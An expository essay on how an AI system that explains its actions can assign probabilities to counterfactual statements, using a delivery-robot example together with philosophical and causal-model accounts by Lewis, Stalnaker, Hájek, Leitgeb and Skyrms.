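# Assigning Degrees of Uncertainty to Counterfactual Statements in AI Explanations

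## Why a statement known to be false has no useful ordinary probability

A counterfactual conditional is a statement of the form "if A had been true, B would have been true", usually made by someone who knows that A was false. A is called the antecedent and B the consequent. People often use counterfactuals to reason about causes, blame and choice. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf may have to explain what it did, and a natural way to explain an action is to describe what would have happened without it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who work on uncertainty in logic-based agents, have this use in mind in *Strength Factors* (2017). The system completes the sentence "Had I not done this, that would have happened" and attaches some measure of certainty to it.

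Suppose a robot that delivers parcels inside a large building takes the lift, and a user asks why. The robot replies, "I would have been late by the corridor." How certain this is matters, because a corridor that would almost certainly have made the robot late justifies the lift far better than one that had only a slight chance of doing so. But the robot's log shows that it did not take the corridor. Probability theory deals with uncertainty about what happened, and the log leaves no uncertainty about which route the robot took.

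In simple cases, people can say how likely a counterfactual is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Asked how likely it is that the coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, most people answer 50%, even though they know nobody did. So there seems to be a number to report, but the usual formulas do not produce it when applied in the usual way to what the speaker now knows.

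### Three uses of one word

Some of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which different fields attach to different things.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define counterfactuals as statements that an agent knows for sure are false. By that definition, "the robot took the corridor" is a counterfactual if the agent knows the robot did not take it, even though the statement contains no "if". Philosophers and linguists use the word for the whole conditional, which can be true when both of its parts are false. For example, the robot did not take the corridor and was not late, but it may still be true that it would have been late if it had taken the corridor. A system that treats this conditional as known to be false because neither part happened has made an error before it calculates anything.

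Even conditionals fit the label "counterfactual" only loosely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says that if a patient, Jones, had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now. The grammar is counterfactual, but the remark is a reason to think that Jones did swallow arsenic. The robot's sentence is of the more common kind, in which the speaker knows the antecedent is false.

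In machine learning, "counterfactual" has a third use. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain input variables had had certain other values and the rest had stayed the same. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. The definition is still current. *ACE* (2025), by Guerrero and Rojas, describes the task as finding the smallest change to the input that produces a desired output. Finding that change may take many queries, but little uncertainty remains afterward, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered input and check the output.

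If the delivery robot explained its choice by changed input, it would say, "Had the alarm been silent, I would have chosen the corridor." If the robot follows a fixed rule, that is simply true. It explains the choice of route but not whether the corridor would have made the robot late, which is what the user wanted to know. From here on, "counterfactual" means the conditional statement.

### Degrees of belief, and who wrote *Hamlet*

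"Probability" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes several concepts, two of which matter here. Credence is an agent's degree of confidence in something, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Chance is a physical matter, independent of what anyone thinks; the encyclopedia's example is the probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 10,000 years. The difference is clearest after the event. Once a coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but a person who has not looked should still be half confident of heads. Similarly, by the time the user asks, the corridor either was or was not full of people, and the only uncertainty left is the robot's own. The number the robot attaches to its explanation is therefore a credence, though it may well be based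 on knowledge of chances or past frequencies.

Conditional probability is the obvious tool for an "if". The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a one given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Frank Ramsey linked conditional probability to conditional statements in a 1929 remark, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) builds its favoured theory on that remark. According to Ramsey, when two people argue about "If p, will q?" and are both unsure about p, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and set their degrees of belief in q on that basis.

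The words "in doubt" are important. Ramsey's recipe suits indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case, and these can differ sharply from counterfactuals built out of the same materials. *Counterfactuals* (2025), a linguistic survey with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, puts two sentences side by side:

- If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, somebody else did.
- If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, somebody else would have.

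Nearly everyone accepts that if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did, because the play exists and somebody must have written it. Hardly anyone accepts that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have, since it would take a remarkable coincidence for another author to produce the same play. Santorio, in *General Triviality for Counterfactuals*, attributes the contrast to two kinds of supposition. To suppose indicatively that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet* is to treat this as a possible fact and fit it to the evidence, which includes the copy on the shelf. To suppose it subjunctively is to depart from the facts and ask how things would have gone, so we can no longer take the copy on the shelf for granted. A person can therefore consistently think the first sentence nearly certain and the second very unlikely, on the same evidence.

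English marks the difference in the form of the conditional. The linguistic survey notes that "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" sounds like a conclusion drawn from thinking about geometry and gravity, while "If kangaroos have no tails, they will topple over" sounds like surprising ignorance of kangaroos. A speaker who has just denied an antecedent cannot comfortably continue with an indicative. A robot that reported "I took the lift; if I took the corridor, I was late" would seem not to know which route it had taken. It should instead say "if I had taken the corridor, I would have been late", whereas Ramsey's two doubters were using the indicative.

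### Three ways to get nothing

K stands for everything the robot knows after the trip, including that it took the lift. A is the statement "the robot took the corridor", and B is the statement "the robot was late". Three quantities from ordinary probability might serve as the value of "if A had been true, B would have been true".

If what is known, K, rules out a statement A, then P(A | K) = 0. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so P(A and B | K) = 0 too, however plausible B is. "I took the corridor and was late" and "I took the corridor and was on time" both get 0. These values are correct about what happened, but they don't help a user compare what might have happened. Further evidence can't raise them if the agent revises its credences in the standard way, by conditional probability, because each new value is a fraction with 0 as its numerator.

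Another candidate is the material conditional of logic textbooks, which is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. It is equivalent to "not A, or B". Since K guarantees "not A", this statement has probability 1 whatever B is. The problem is that "not A, or the robot was late" and "not A, or the robot was on time" then both have probability 1. In the 1940s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same complaint about a piece of butter that nobody had heated. On this reading, it is true that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F, and also true that it would not have.

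A material conditional can get a misleadingly high probability even when its antecedent is only unlikely, not known to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicatives describes someone who is 90% sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and who gives 1% to her getting the offer and declining it and 9% to her getting it and accepting. Sue declines in 1 of the 10 percentage points where there is an offer, so "she will decline if they offer it" should get 10%. The material conditional gets 91%, and 90 of those points come from the chance that there is no offer.

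Defenders of the material conditional reply that someone who knows for sure that Harry didn't do it has no use for thoughts that begin "If Harry did it", so there is no practice of judging such conditionals for the theory to contradict. This reply has some force for indicative conditionals, but it doesn't help a system that explains its actions, because such a system regularly considers antecedents it knows to be false.

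That leaves conditional probability, and here the arithmetic simply stops:

P(B | A and K) = P(A and B | K) / P(A | K) = 0/0.

The result is undefined, which is worse than a low number. The same encyclopedia entry accepts this limit for indicatives, because someone who takes it as known that Ann is in Paris does not think in the form "If Ann is not in Paris", though they can think "If Ann had not been in Paris". The philosopher Alan Hájek treats the limit as a fault in the formula. He calls the ratio "mute" when the condition has probability zero, and holds that the conditional probability may still be well defined. Some repairs take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, but one must still decide what value to put in. Programmers should be wary of code that catches the division by zero and returns 0 or 1, because that value is made up and people who use the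 output will be unable to tell.

In all three cases the difficulty is that K contains too much. To consider the corridor, the robot must set aside the fact that it took the lift, but it is hard to decide what else to set aside with it.

### The delivery robot

An example shows how much depends on that decision. The corridor is busy with probability 0.3. A sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if the corridor is busy and 0.2 if it is clear. The robot takes the lift if the alarm sounds and the corridor otherwise. If it takes the corridor, it is late exactly when the corridor is busy. If it takes the lift, it is late with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. On the day in question, the alarm sounded, and the robot took the lift and was on time.

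Before the trip there were four possibilities for the corridor and the alarm:

| Corridor | Alarm | Route taken | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Sounds | Lift | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Busy | Silent | Corridor | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Clear | Sounds | Lift | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Clear | Silent | Corridor | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

The robot could give "I would have been late by the corridor" one of four values, depending on which rows it uses.

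The probability is undefined if we condition on everything the robot now knows and then add that it took the corridor. The alarm sounded, so only the two rows with an alarm remain. The robot doesn't take the corridor in either row, so calculating the probability again requires dividing by zero.

The answer **0.05** is the ordinary conditional probability of being late given the corridor, assessed before the trip, when the corridor was still possible. Ernest Adams proposed a rule of this kind for counterfactuals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a counterfactual is assertable in proportion to the conditional probability that the agent assigned before learning that the antecedent was false. The robot takes the corridor in the two silent rows, which have a total probability of 0.59, and it is late in the one that has probability 0.03, so the result is 0.03/0.59, or about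 0.05. The result is low because, under the robot's rule, being in the corridor is a sign that the alarm was silent and hence that the corridor was probably clear. Choosing a later moment cannot bring the alarm in, because the rule excludes the corridor once the alarm has sounded.

Suppose someone sends the robot down the corridor regardless of the alarm. This intervention sets the route from outside and cuts the link between route and alarm. In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1994), Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl interpret counterfactuals similarly, with the antecedent made true by an outside action that is independent of the other relationships. If one also ignores what the alarm revealed, all four rows count. The robot is late in the two where the corridor is busy, so the probability that it is late is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

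Suppose we force the corridor in the same way but keep the alarm, because it did sound and a different route would not have changed that. Only the two alarm rows remain, with a total probability of 0.41. The corridor was busy in the row with probability 0.27, so the value is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. The robot's being on time doesn't change this value, because delays in the lift are independent of the crowd in the corridor. A general procedure can compute such values from a causal model, but the table is enough for an example this small.

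The gap between 0.05 and 0.30 comes from the difference between observing and intervening. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) illustrates this difference with students. Those who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but it would be foolish to advise a struggling student to spend less time, since aptitude may well explain both. Similarly, robots found in the corridor are seldom late because they go there when the sensor suggests it is clear.

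The probabilities 0.30 and 0.66 differ because only 0.66 takes into account evidence about the particular day. The 0.30 figure is the average of 0.66 for days with an alarm and 0.05 for days without one, weighted by how often each kind of day occurs (0.41 and 0.59). It describes a typical day, but the user asked about a day on which the alarm went off.

The same point applies beyond robots and lifts. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) considers a student who missed a revision class and failed the exam. Given those facts, the probability that the student passes in the alternative course of events is about 0.24 if we make the student attend the class in that alternative, and about 0.18 if we keep the student away. We can compute a probability only after specifying both what we treat as observed and what we force.

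The easiest candidate to calculate is also the worst for this purpose. An engineer with the robot's log can count the corridor trips, count how many were late, and get 0.05 in a minute. Counting corridor trips can't yield 0.66, because the robot never takes the corridor when the alarm sounds and the log therefore contains no such trip, however long it runs. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that manipulate objects, makes the general point that a deterministic policy supplies no evidence about the alternatives it never takes. To get 0.66, one has to assume that a busy corridor would have delayed the robot on an alarm day just as it does on a silent one. The example stipulates this, but nothing guarantees it in a real building.

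Suppose the user is the building's manager, who is wondering whether the sensor is worth keeping and knows that the lift makes the robot late one time in ten. If the robot reports 0.05, taking the lift looks like a mistake, because the robot seems to have accepted a 0.1 risk of being late to avoid a 0.05 risk. She might reasonably disconnect the sensor and send every delivery down the corridor. The robot would then be late on 30% of its trips, up from about 7% now (0.41 × 0.1 for the lift, plus 0.03 for the times when the corridor is busy and the alarm fails to sound).

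If the robot reports 0.30, she will see that the lift was the better choice but greatly underrate it, because the risk in the corridor that day was more than twice that. The figure 0.66 can also mislead her if she takes it as a forecast for every delivery by the corridor, for which 0.30 is right. If the robot says only "I would have been late by the corridor (30%)", she cannot tell whether the figure is about that morning or mornings in general.

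## Deciding what the sentence claims

Suppose the robot reports 0.66 and makes clear that the figure is about that morning. The manager can still ask what has that probability. Everyone knows what would make "the corridor was busy" true, but it is less obvious what would make "I would have been late by the corridor" true, since the robot never went there. A truth condition is a rule that specifies what makes any sentence of a given form true. Philosophers have proposed several for counterfactuals, and the same sentence about the same facts can have a probability of 0 under one rule and well over a half under another. The designer of an explainer therefore has to choose a rule before calculating the probability.

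### One closest world or all of them

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On the strict analysis, which goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in the 1890s, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in every relevant world where its antecedent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem for this analysis. People accept "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" but not "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit." Yet if the match lights in every relevant world where it is struck, it also lights in any of those worlds where the room has no oxygen. Defenders of the strict analysis answer that mentioning oxygen changes which worlds are relevant.

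Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, ranked worlds by how close they are to the actual one, so that airless rooms count only when the antecedent brings them in. They disagreed about ties:

- For Stalnaker, "if A had been true, B would have been true" is true when B holds at the single closest world where A holds.
- For Lewis, it is true when B holds at all of the closest worlds where A holds.

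The two accounts disagree about a fair coin that nobody tosses. In some worlds where someone tosses it, the coin lands heads, and in others it lands tails. Neither kind of world is closer to the actual world. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds include both kinds, so "if someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is false, and so is the same sentence with "tails". Anyone who knows the coin is fair should then give each sentence a credence of 0, although most people say 50%. The strict analysis has the same awkward result.

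Stalnaker's account requires a single closest world, but the facts do not determine which one it is. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek quotes Stalnaker's story of someone who runs off with a fair coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it. The two then argue about how it would have landed. If the thief had taken the coin after the toss, one of them would certainly be right, but because it was never tossed, Stalnaker is inclined to say that neither is. His account therefore does not by itself give a probability of one half that the coin would have landed heads. To get that number, one has to treat the closest world as if it were an unknown fact and divide one's credence among the candidates in proportion to their chances. This step is possible on Stalnaker's account because the sentence is true on some ways of breaking the tie and false on others. Lewis's account rules it out,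 because the tie already makes the sentence false.

Neither account specifies which worlds are closest, and the closest worlds may change with the conversation. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, when people are discussing his ruthlessness. It can also be right to say he would have used catapults, when they are discussing his weapons. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek objects to appealing to "most similar" worlds at all, though he grants that the approach has unusually wide agreement among philosophers.

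### "Would" and "might"

The dispute over ties is also a dispute over a logical principle called conditional excluded middle, which says that either B would have been true if A had been, or B would have been false if A had been. Stalnaker's account guarantees this principle because it evaluates B at a single world, where B is either true or false. The principle fails on Lewis's account in the case of the coin.

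Ordinary speech supports the principle. A well-known example supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* observes that a world where both are Italian seems no closer than one where both are French. But Mandelkern points out in *Talking about worlds* that even Lewis admitted it sounds contradictory to deny that Bizet would have been Italian and also deny that he would not have been. *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, re-examines the related evidence that denying that a coin would have landed heads sounds just like saying that it would not have.

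Lewis held another principle that sounds equally natural. Duality equates "if A had been true, B might have been true" with the denial of "if A had been true, B would have been false". Unfortunately, nobody who reasons classically can keep both principles:

1. Suppose that B might have been true if A had been.
2. By duality, it is not the case that B would have been false.
3. By conditional excluded middle, B would have been true or B would have been false.
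4. So B would have been true.

The converse is easier. If B would have been true, and A is possible, then it is not the case that B would have been false, so by duality B might have been true. "Would" and "might" have become equivalent. Since the coin might have landed heads and might have landed tails, it would have landed heads and would have landed tails, which is absurd. (A similar collapse threatens credences in "would" and "might" statements, by a different argument.)

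Lewis gives up conditional excluded middle, while Stalnaker gives up duality and takes "might" to mean, roughly, that the speaker cannot rule out the corresponding "would". A robot that says "I might have been late by the corridor" is therefore describing the corridor on Lewis's account and its own knowledge on Stalnaker's. The difference matters to a user deciding whether to send someone to measure the corridor.

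### Does a leftover chance make it false?

Hájek thinks that the coin is nothing special and that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, sets out the argument in a form much like this:

1. If Ann had jumped, there would have been a minute chance of her not coming down, since quantum mechanics allows the particles of her body to end up somewhere far away.
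2. Whatever would have had a chance of happening could have happened. So Ann could have failed to come down.
3. "She would have come down" and "she could have failed to come down" cannot both be true.
4. So it is false that she would have come down.

Almost any event could replace the jump. Hájek also has a companion argument that does not depend on chancy physics. "If I had dropped the plate" does not specify how the plate leaves the hand, and some of the ways it could leave would land it somewhere other than the floor. "If I had taken the corridor" likewise leaves speed and timing unspecified.

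Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. His example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of landing heads on each toss. If that chance is enough for "it would land heads", then in a run of 100 million tosses, for each toss it would be true that the coin would land heads. By a principle called agglomeration, things that would each be true would be true together, so the coin would land heads every time. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the same high-chance rule implies that the coin would *not* land heads every time. This argument works for any threshold below 1.

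Lewis's own defence was to call a freakish but lawful coincidence a "quasi-miracle" and hold that worlds containing one are further from the actual world, so they do not make ordinary counterfactuals false. John Hawthorne replied with a monkey whose brain gives it a 20% chance of typing a dissertation if it sits down at a keyboard. Every particular way of typing one is wildly improbable and remarkable, so Lewis's account puts all of those worlds far away. It then counts as true that the monkey would have typed junk, which is wrong if the chance of a dissertation is 20%. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, suggests on Lewis's behalf that "remarkable" should mean surprising to someone who knew all the relevant facts. But what would surprise such a person is itself a counterfactual matter, and Lewis wanted to explain counterfactuals in other terms. Williams concludes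 that the case against Lewis is strong and replaces remarkableness with a notion of typicality.

Other replies accept that chance leaves the matter open but deny that this makes the sentence false. Stefánsson (2017) posits facts about what would have happened that make counterfactuals true and that nothing else explains. Kocurek compares counterfactuals with predictions. When a toss is chancy, "This coin will land heads" is unsettled rather than false, and he thinks "it would have landed heads" is unsettled in the same way. Hájek sees a difference, because a prediction is eventually settled and a counterfactual never is. Kocurek grants the difference but doubts that it makes chancy counterfactuals false. He also shows that steps 2 and 3 of the argument, together with some modest logical rules, make it inconsistent to say that a tossed coin would have some chance of heads and some chance of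 tails. This is a serious problem for Hájek, who relies on such statements being true.

Boylan raises a different objection in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*. He argues that the reasoning behind Hájek's view also applies to "if you drop the plate, it will smash". From this and some plausible principles about knowledge, he concludes that nobody could know that a plate already falling from someone's hand is going to smash. If that is right, accepting Hájek's view means giving up much more than a few loose turns of phrase.

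The replies together make Hájek's conclusion hard to accept, but an AI system can still give useful explanations if it is true. Hájek regards ordinary counterfactuals as false but useful, because similar statements are true, such as "if Ann had jumped, she would almost certainly have come down". A system that uses probabilities can make such statements. But it must not adopt his truth condition and then report only its credence in the ordinary counterfactual. If the corridor would have had a 0.999 chance of making the robot late, "I would have been late" would count as false and get a value of 0, and the user would think the corridor was perfectly safe.

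### Settling for a high chance

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, allows for exceptions in the truth condition itself. The counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true when the conditional chance of B given A, not anyone's credence, is very high. "Very high" may mean exactly 1, close to 1 in a deliberately vague sense, or at least some fixed number. In the last case, Leitgeb speaks of approximate truth.

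The delivery robot as described so far cannot show what difference this makes. With the crowd held as it was, nothing in the corridor is left to chance, so all the accounts give its sentence the same credence, 0.66. Suppose instead that a busy corridor delays the robot with a chance of 0.9 and a clear one never does. Suppose too that nothing but chance distinguishes the worlds where the robot gets through a busy corridor on time from those where it does not. The credences then come apart:

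| Truth condition | The coin would have landed heads | The robot would have been late |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 0 | 0 |
| Stalnaker, with credence spread by chance | 0.5 | 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.59 |
| Leitgeb, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Leitgeb, threshold 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.66 in Leitgeb's row is the robot's credence that the corridor was in a state that would have made lateness likely enough, not the probability of being late. Leitgeb distinguishes this belief in the truth of the counterfactual from the degree to which one accepts B on supposing A, which is 0.59 here, and proves that the two cannot always agree in a chancy world. The last row shows how much the credence depends on the threshold, which rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while the building stays the same.

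There are also logical drawbacks, which Leitgeb discusses in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (2012). The counterfactual "if A, then B would be true" can be true even though A happened and B did not, because that may have been the rare exception. One can therefore no longer use modus ponens to infer B from A and the counterfactual. This matters less for an explainer, who knows that A is false. Leitgeb also shows that the failure cannot arise when A and B are both earlier than the time at which one evaluates the chances.

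Agglomeration is a more practical worry. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the robot would have had an independent 0.96 chance of being on time for each of ten deliveries. Then "the robot would have been on time" is approximately true of each delivery, but the chance that it would have been on time for all ten is only about 0.66. A system that stores ten such sentences as true and joins them with "and" will mislead people. The vague reading of "very high" preserves agglomeration, but lotteries are a problem for it. If a million-ticket lottery had been held, it seems right to say of each ticket that it would have lost, even though some ticket would have won. Leitgeb suggests that people would, if pressed, give up each of the million sentences, and that lotteries may not be ordinary cases because their probabilities are exact.

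Leitgeb also has to drop duality. Under duality, "B might have been true" means only that it is not the case that B would very probably have been false, so it would be wrong to say that a very unlikely event might have happened.

The uncertainty of a counterfactual is 1 minus its conditional chance. When an inference is valid in Leitgeb's logic and the antecedents involved have some chance of being true, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For example, two premises with conditional chances of 0.98 guarantee a conclusion with a conditional chance of at least 0.96. Leitgeb proposes the semantics as an account of what truth conditions ought to be, not as an analysis of what English speakers already mean. Designers are free to adopt such a proposal, as long as they tell users the threshold.

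### How much of the past may change

Someone who knows the robot's rule might reason that if the robot had taken the corridor, the alarm would have to have been silent, so the robot would probably have been on time. Reasoning from a supposed event back to different causes is called backtracking.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example about two friends. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help. Lewis thinks that each conclusion can be right in a suitable conversation, but that people normally hold the past fixed and soon go back to doing so when they have let it vary. The clumsy phrase "would have to have been" is a sign that they are letting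 it vary.

He describes the normal reading by a recipe. Keep history as it was until shortly before the time of the antecedent, change no more than it takes to make the antecedent true, and let the laws of nature run from there. The short run-up is necessary because a match lying a foot from the matchbox cannot be struck at that very instant without crossing the gap in no time. For the robot, one imagines that some brief fault steers it into the corridor although the alarm has sounded. The crowd stays as it was, and the value is 0.66. (An intervention in a causal model does much the same job.)

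Allowing the past to change does not by itself change the value. If only the alarm may change, the sensor failed to go off that morning, the crowd is still whatever it was, and the value is still 0.66. The value falls to 0.05 only if the crowd may change too, which means imagining a typical morning when the alarm is silent. A designer who permits backtracking therefore has to specify how far back it goes.

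What happened after the antecedent can also distort the answer. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" could turn out false on Lewis's account, because a world where the signal fizzles out in the wire looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied with a ranking of what makes a world close to ours. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of natural law comes first, followed by matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding even small breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. The fizzling signal requires an extra small breach and produces only rough resemblance, since Nixon's fingerprint is still on the button.

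A programmer could easily repeat the mistake Fine had in mind. Suppose the software measures closeness by counting matching log entries. The robot was on time, so a world where it enters a packed corridor and somehow arrives on time matches the log better than one where it arrives late. The software would therefore report that taking the corridor, or any other route, would have made no difference.

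The manager wants to know whether the lift was the right choice, which depends on what would have happened if the robot had taken the corridor that morning, so the past should stay fixed. Backtracking suits the question of how the robot decides, which can be answered without a figure for lateness.

### "The corridor or the stairs"

Suppose the robot can also climb stairs, and would have been late that way with probability 0.2, independently of the crowd in the corridor. It says, "Had I taken the corridor or the stairs, I would have been late." Most people take this to mean both that it would have been late by the corridor and that it would have been late by the stairs. Inferring both statements from the "or" sentence is called simplification. If the sentence means both, its probability is 0.66 for the corridor times 0.2 for the stairs, or about 0.13.

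Simplification does not always work, however. Suppose Spain would have preferred the Axis if it had entered the Second World War. Then it is true that if Spain had fought for the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. Simplification implies that if Spain had fought for the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Closest-world accounts avoid this result because the closest worlds where "A or B" holds may all be worlds where B holds, but they do not explain why simplification usually sounds right. Cariani and Goldstein's *Homogenous Alternative Semantics* keeps both simplification and conditional excluded middle, but in its logic a chain of valid steps can produce an invalid argument.

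In a causal model, an "or" can be made true in several ways, and the model does not specify which to use. In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) consider a firing squad with two soldiers and a prisoner who is known to have died. The probability that he would have survived is 0.598 if one particular soldier had held fire and 0.9 if both had. For "if one or the other had held fire", they average over the three ways of making this true and get about 0.64. Ways that require larger changes to the model get less weight, but whatever the weights, they require the result to lie between the lowest and highest of the values being averaged. The robot's two routes are settings of a single variable and require equal changes to the model, so the same method gives (0.66 + 0.2)/2, or 0.43.

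Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* instead weights the possibilities by how likely they are. That explains why "if it were raining or snowing in Washington, it would be raining" sounds true, since rain is much more common there. If the robot were nine times as likely to use the corridor as the stairs, its sentence would get a probability of 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.61. The candidates so far are 0.13, 0.43 and 0.61.

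Small changes in wording also matter, even when the antecedents are equivalent in classical logic. Lassiter reports an experiment by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion in which a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and both switches are up. Most participants agreed that the light would be off if switch A or switch B were not up. Most did not agree that it would be off if the switches were not both up, apparently because they also pictured both switches down.

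Sentences without "or" can also have this problem. Lassiter quotes Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician, and asks which of all the other professions one is supposed to imagine. "Had I not taken the lift", the form an AI system will naturally use to explain an action, has the same problem because the corridor, the stairs and staying put are all ways of not taking the lift. The best remedy is to give each alternative its own sentence and its own number, 0.66 for the corridor and 0.2 for the stairs.

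### What to write down first

The words "I would have been late by the corridor" do not settle any of these questions, so the designer has to settle them in a record that goes with the number. For the delivery robot it might read as follows:

1. The antecedent is that the robot entered the corridor at 9:02 at its normal speed. It is not that the robot "did not take the lift".
2. "Late" means after 9:10.
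3. Everything up to 9:02 stays as it was, including the crowd and the alarm. Nothing that happened afterwards counts towards closeness.
4. The sentence is true if the robot is late at the closest world where it enters the corridor. Where chance leaves a tie, credence follows the chances.
5. The number is the robot's credence that the sentence is true.

The fifth entry is easy to forget because a probability can be part of the claim as well as a measure of confidence in it. If a busy corridor has a 90% chance of delaying the robot, the robot can say that it is 59% confident that it would have been late. It can also say that it is 66% confident that it would have had a 90% chance of being late. Both reports are correct, but "I would probably have been late" could mean either.

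## Setting the value by supposing the antecedent

The table of crowds and alarms gave 0.66 for the delivery robot with a single division. A general method has to specify what an agent does with its credences when it supposes something it knows to be false. Most proposals start from Ramsey's advice to the two people arguing about "If p, will q?", which philosophers now call the Ramsey test: credence in "if A, B" should equal credence in B on the supposition that A. For a counterfactual, the supposition is subjunctive. If P(B // A) stands for an agent's credence in B on the subjunctive supposition of A, then

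P(if A had been true, B would have been true) = P(B // A).

In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2021) illustrates the two kinds of supposition with Jim, an investor who rarely loses money. Jim is thinking of buying ostrich-farming futures, which look like a bubble to everyone else. It seems right that if Jim does buy them, he will make a lot of money, since the purchase would suggest that they are better than they look. It also seems right that if he were to buy them, he would lose money, because here we imagine the purchase without treating it as a clue about the market. Similarly, the robot's 0.05 came from treating the corridor as a clue, and its 0.66 from treating it as a departure from the facts.

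The equation is trivial if P(B // A) just means credence in the counterfactual. Schwarz's *Subjunctive conditional probability* (2018) therefore looks for an account of subjunctive supposition that doesn't mention counterfactuals, and finds three candidates in debates about rational choice.

### Chances, nearest worlds and causal partitions

Brian Skyrms proposed in 1980 that an agent should set its credence by what it expects the chances to have been. Schultheis (2023), in *Counterfactual Probability*, states the thesis this way: credence in a counterfactual should equal one's rational expectation of the chance, at a relevant past time, of the consequent conditional on the antecedent. In symbols, with Ch for chance at that time,

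P(B // A) = Σ x · P(Ch(B | A) = x).

One's credence in a counterfactual should be the average of the values the conditional chance might have had, weighted by one's credence in each value. Schultheis gives the example of a coin that nobody flipped at noon. Its chance of landing heads if flipped was either 30% or 60%, and the two are equally credible. Credence that the coin would have landed heads should then be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 45%.

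The delivery robot's chance of being late in the corridor was 1 if the corridor was busy and 0 if it was clear. After hearing the alarm, the robot has credence 0.66 that the corridor was busy, so the expected chance is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.66. If a busy corridor delays the robot with a chance of only 0.9, the expected chance is 0.59.

What counts as a chance matters a great deal. Moss presents a case from John Hawthorne in *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, and Schwarz adds numbers to it in *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*. Someone has a 0.1 chance of having a rare disease. The chance of making a certain bodily movement is 0.99 for people with the disease and 0.01 for people without it. The movement kills anyone who has the disease. By Bayes's theorem, the chance of the disease given the movement is 0.099/0.108, or about 0.92, so the chance of death given the movement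 is at least that high. But the movement doesn't cause the disease, so credence that this person would die if they made the movement should be only about 0.1.

Schwarz concludes that Skyrms's thesis needs a conception of chance that goes beyond statistical correlation. For someone who has the disease, the chance of dying given the movement is 1, and for anyone else it is practically 0. Averaging those values gives 0.1. The 0.05 in the robot's log could likewise be mistaken for a chance, because it is an accurate statistic about trips by the corridor. But chances are sometimes hard to distinguish from statistical correlations. Skyrms and others want to count the probabilities of statistical mechanics, such as the high probability that ice will melt in hot coffee, as chances, and those look statistical too.

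We must also choose the "relevant past time." Once the alarm has sounded, the robot's rule gives it zero chance of taking the corridor, so the chance conditional on taking it is undefined. One can allow for a rare fault that steers the robot into the corridor anyway, as in Lewis's recipe. *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes, 2024) instead rewinds to a time when the antecedent had a reasonable probability, which for the robot is before the alarm. If the crowd had already gathered by then, the value is still 0.66. If it had not, supposing that the robot took the corridor makes it likely that the alarm stayed silent and the passage was clear, so the value drops to 0.05.

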